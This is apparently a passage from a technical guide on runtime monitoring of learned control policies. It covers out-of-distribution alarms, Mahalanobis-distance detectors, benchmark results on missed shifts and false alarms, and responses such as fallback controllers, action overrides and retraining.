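The simplest monitor checks live readings against the 1st and 99th percentiles from the audit before training, and raises an alarm when one falls outside them. It takes little compute and identifies the feature responsible. But even without drift, each feature is outside its limits 2 per cent of the time, so a monitor of 20 independent features raises an alarm at 33 per cent of steps, and one of 100 independent features at 87 per cent.

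Wider limits reduce the false alarms but are hard to estimate. To keep the total false-alarm rate for 20 features at 1 per cent, each feature could exceed its limits only once in 2,000 readings, and a log of a few thousand readings contains hardly any values that extreme.

An alarm works better if it requires several unusual readings, such as at least six of a feature's last 50 falling outside its percentiles. If readings are independent and there is no drift, the chance of a false alarm at any given time is about one in 2,100 per feature, or 1 per cent for 20 features. After a jump to a load of 200, the alarm sounds within about six readings. If the mean rises only from 100 to 115, about ten readings in 50 exceed the upper limit, so the alarm usually still sounds. Real readings tend to resemble their neighbours and so cross the limits in clusters, so the engineer should use a held-out log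 to set the required number.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step means about 25 false alarms in a normal run of 500 steps. To limit false alarms per run instead, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the highest monitor score from each of a set of successful runs and derives the threshold from those maxima. With 99 such runs, setting the threshold at the 95th-smallest maximum keeps the chance of any alarm in a normal run to about 5 per cent, but only while normal runs still resemble the original 99.

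### Detecting unfamiliar combinations

Alarms on single features miss new combinations of familiar values, such as a high load with a short queue. The Mahalanobis distance detects them by accounting for correlations between features. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, its square is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose load and queue length have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above their means, the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², is 2.4. If load is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and queue length is 1.5 below, d² is 45. For normally distributed features, only 1 per cent of training readings have a d² above 9.2.

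Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this distance to the last hidden layer of policies for six Atari games. They tested it on sets in which half the images were abnormal. The basic version detected most images designed to mislead the policy. But when the abnormal images came from other games, it classified only about 50 per cent of images correctly for Breakout, which is no better than guessing.

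A version that estimated the mean and correlations from the most tightly clustered data reached about 90 per cent on the same Breakout tests, but still only 46 per cent at distinguishing Space Invaders images from Asterix images. The unfamiliar images may have produced familiar activations in the policy's inner layers, so it is safer to monitor the raw inputs as well.

Newer detectors also check whether the system responds to actions as it did in training. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten policies in each. They measured the chance that a detector gives a step under a shift a higher score than a normal step at the same point in an episode. Guessing would give 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance on observations reached 0.827,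 and their own detector reached 0.958.

Their detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and also to predict backwards. It flags steps where the two predictions fit in an unusual way. The backward model added no significant benefit on this measure, and they recommend the version without it. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped more than any other component they tested.

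Detectors that use simple statistics can also do well. The one in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two numbers per input: the mean of a recent window, and how closely the latest reading resembles the rest of that window. It matched or beat detectors that need about 600 times more computation.

### Missed shifts and false alarms

A lower alarm threshold misses fewer shifts but raises more false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured both errors for a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, with 20 episodes per type of shift. For each type of shift, the table uses the detector that best separated it from normal operation. The middle column gives the share of normal steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of shifted steps. The last column gives the average detection delay, out of a maximum of 334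 steps, with the threshold each detector would use in practice.

| Shift | False alarms, per cent | Delay in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden change in level and spread of inputs | 0.6 | 0 |
| Movements scaled by a constant factor | 17.0 | 297 |
| The same scaling, growing gradually | 48.7 | 326 |
| Observations arriving late | 84.6 | 323 |

In the last three rows, the detector's threshold is the highest score in a set of normal data. This cautious threshold causes few false alarms, but the detector often raises no alarm before the episode ends. Another detector distinguished the constant scaling from normal data almost as well, and raised the alarm after 27 steps on average.

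A sudden jump in input scale is therefore the easy case to detect. The figure for gradual scaling looks worse partly because the researchers counted all 200 steps over which the scaling grew as shifted, so catching 95 per cent of them meant flagging steps where almost nothing had changed. Larger shifts were also easier to detect. For constant scaling, false alarms fell from 69.5 per cent at the mildest setting to 17.0 per cent at the strongest.

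Many detectors' scores also rise during normal episodes. If the load climbs every afternoon, a detector can appear to work only because the engineer compares a shifted afternoon with a normal morning. Comparing scores from the same time of day avoids this.

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second model that filters out harmless changes in a scene before raising an alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the policy's behaviour for actions that are inconsistent from one moment to the next, and for consistent actions that make no progress, such as a constant output that leaves the robot stalled.

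A learned monitor has its own training range. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four robot models to a monitor trained to predict failure. On the original task, a failing run got a higher score than a successful one 62 per cent of the time. After a switch to another task and policy version, this fell to 54 per cent. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded, raised the figure to a still modest 66 per cent.

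Jadhav and colleagues adjust the alarm threshold separately, and only after successful runs, because a false alarm can occur only in a successful run. For a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. This method controls the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures.

### Responding to an alarm

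The right response depends on how long the shift lasts and what the policy controls. Clipping is reasonable for a brief spike in one feature, which is often a faulty reading, but not for a lasting shift.

Handing over to a simple controller is safer if it works at any scale, as the rule of 1.25 times the load does. Rotman and colleagues tested three signals for switching from a learned video-streaming policy to a safer default. Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty about future reward were both promising. Uncertainty about the action did much worse, which fits the finding that networks can become more confident far from their training data. The program should return control to the learned policy only after the inputs have stayed in range for some time, because otherwise the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

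The fallback also has to take over in time. In the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + a, suppose the equipment can deliver an action of up to 2. A good controller can recover from any state below 20. If the state starts at 14 under the saturated network, it passes 20 at the fifteenth step, so an alarm that needs 20 steps of evidence comes too late.

A milder option is to overrule only the actions that break a rule. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, a 2026 paper, describes a program that calculates the lowest and highest acceptable video bitrate at each moment. If the streaming policy chooses a bitrate below this range, the program replaces it with the option in the range that the policy scored highest. Xie and colleagues found that a rule that adapted to the situation usually reduced severe stalls more than a fixed rule did, but it also overruled the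 policy more often and could lower viewing quality.

Stopping is safe only if the system can wait. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* paused five robot policies after a change during an episode. Success rose by 19 to 28 percentage points for four policies and fell by 16 for the fifth. Replaying actions from an undisturbed run instead of pausing lowered success for all five. For an overloaded web service, stopping means leaving capacity unchanged, which could be the worst response.

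Retraining is the lasting fix when the policy lacks information or the relation has changed. The fallback can run the system while engineers collect data, but its log contains only the fallback's actions. A policy cloned from that log will at best imitate the fallback, so improving on it requires expert demonstrations or a simulator updated to the new conditions. The retrained policy also needs new alarm limits, because the old ones were set for the old training range.
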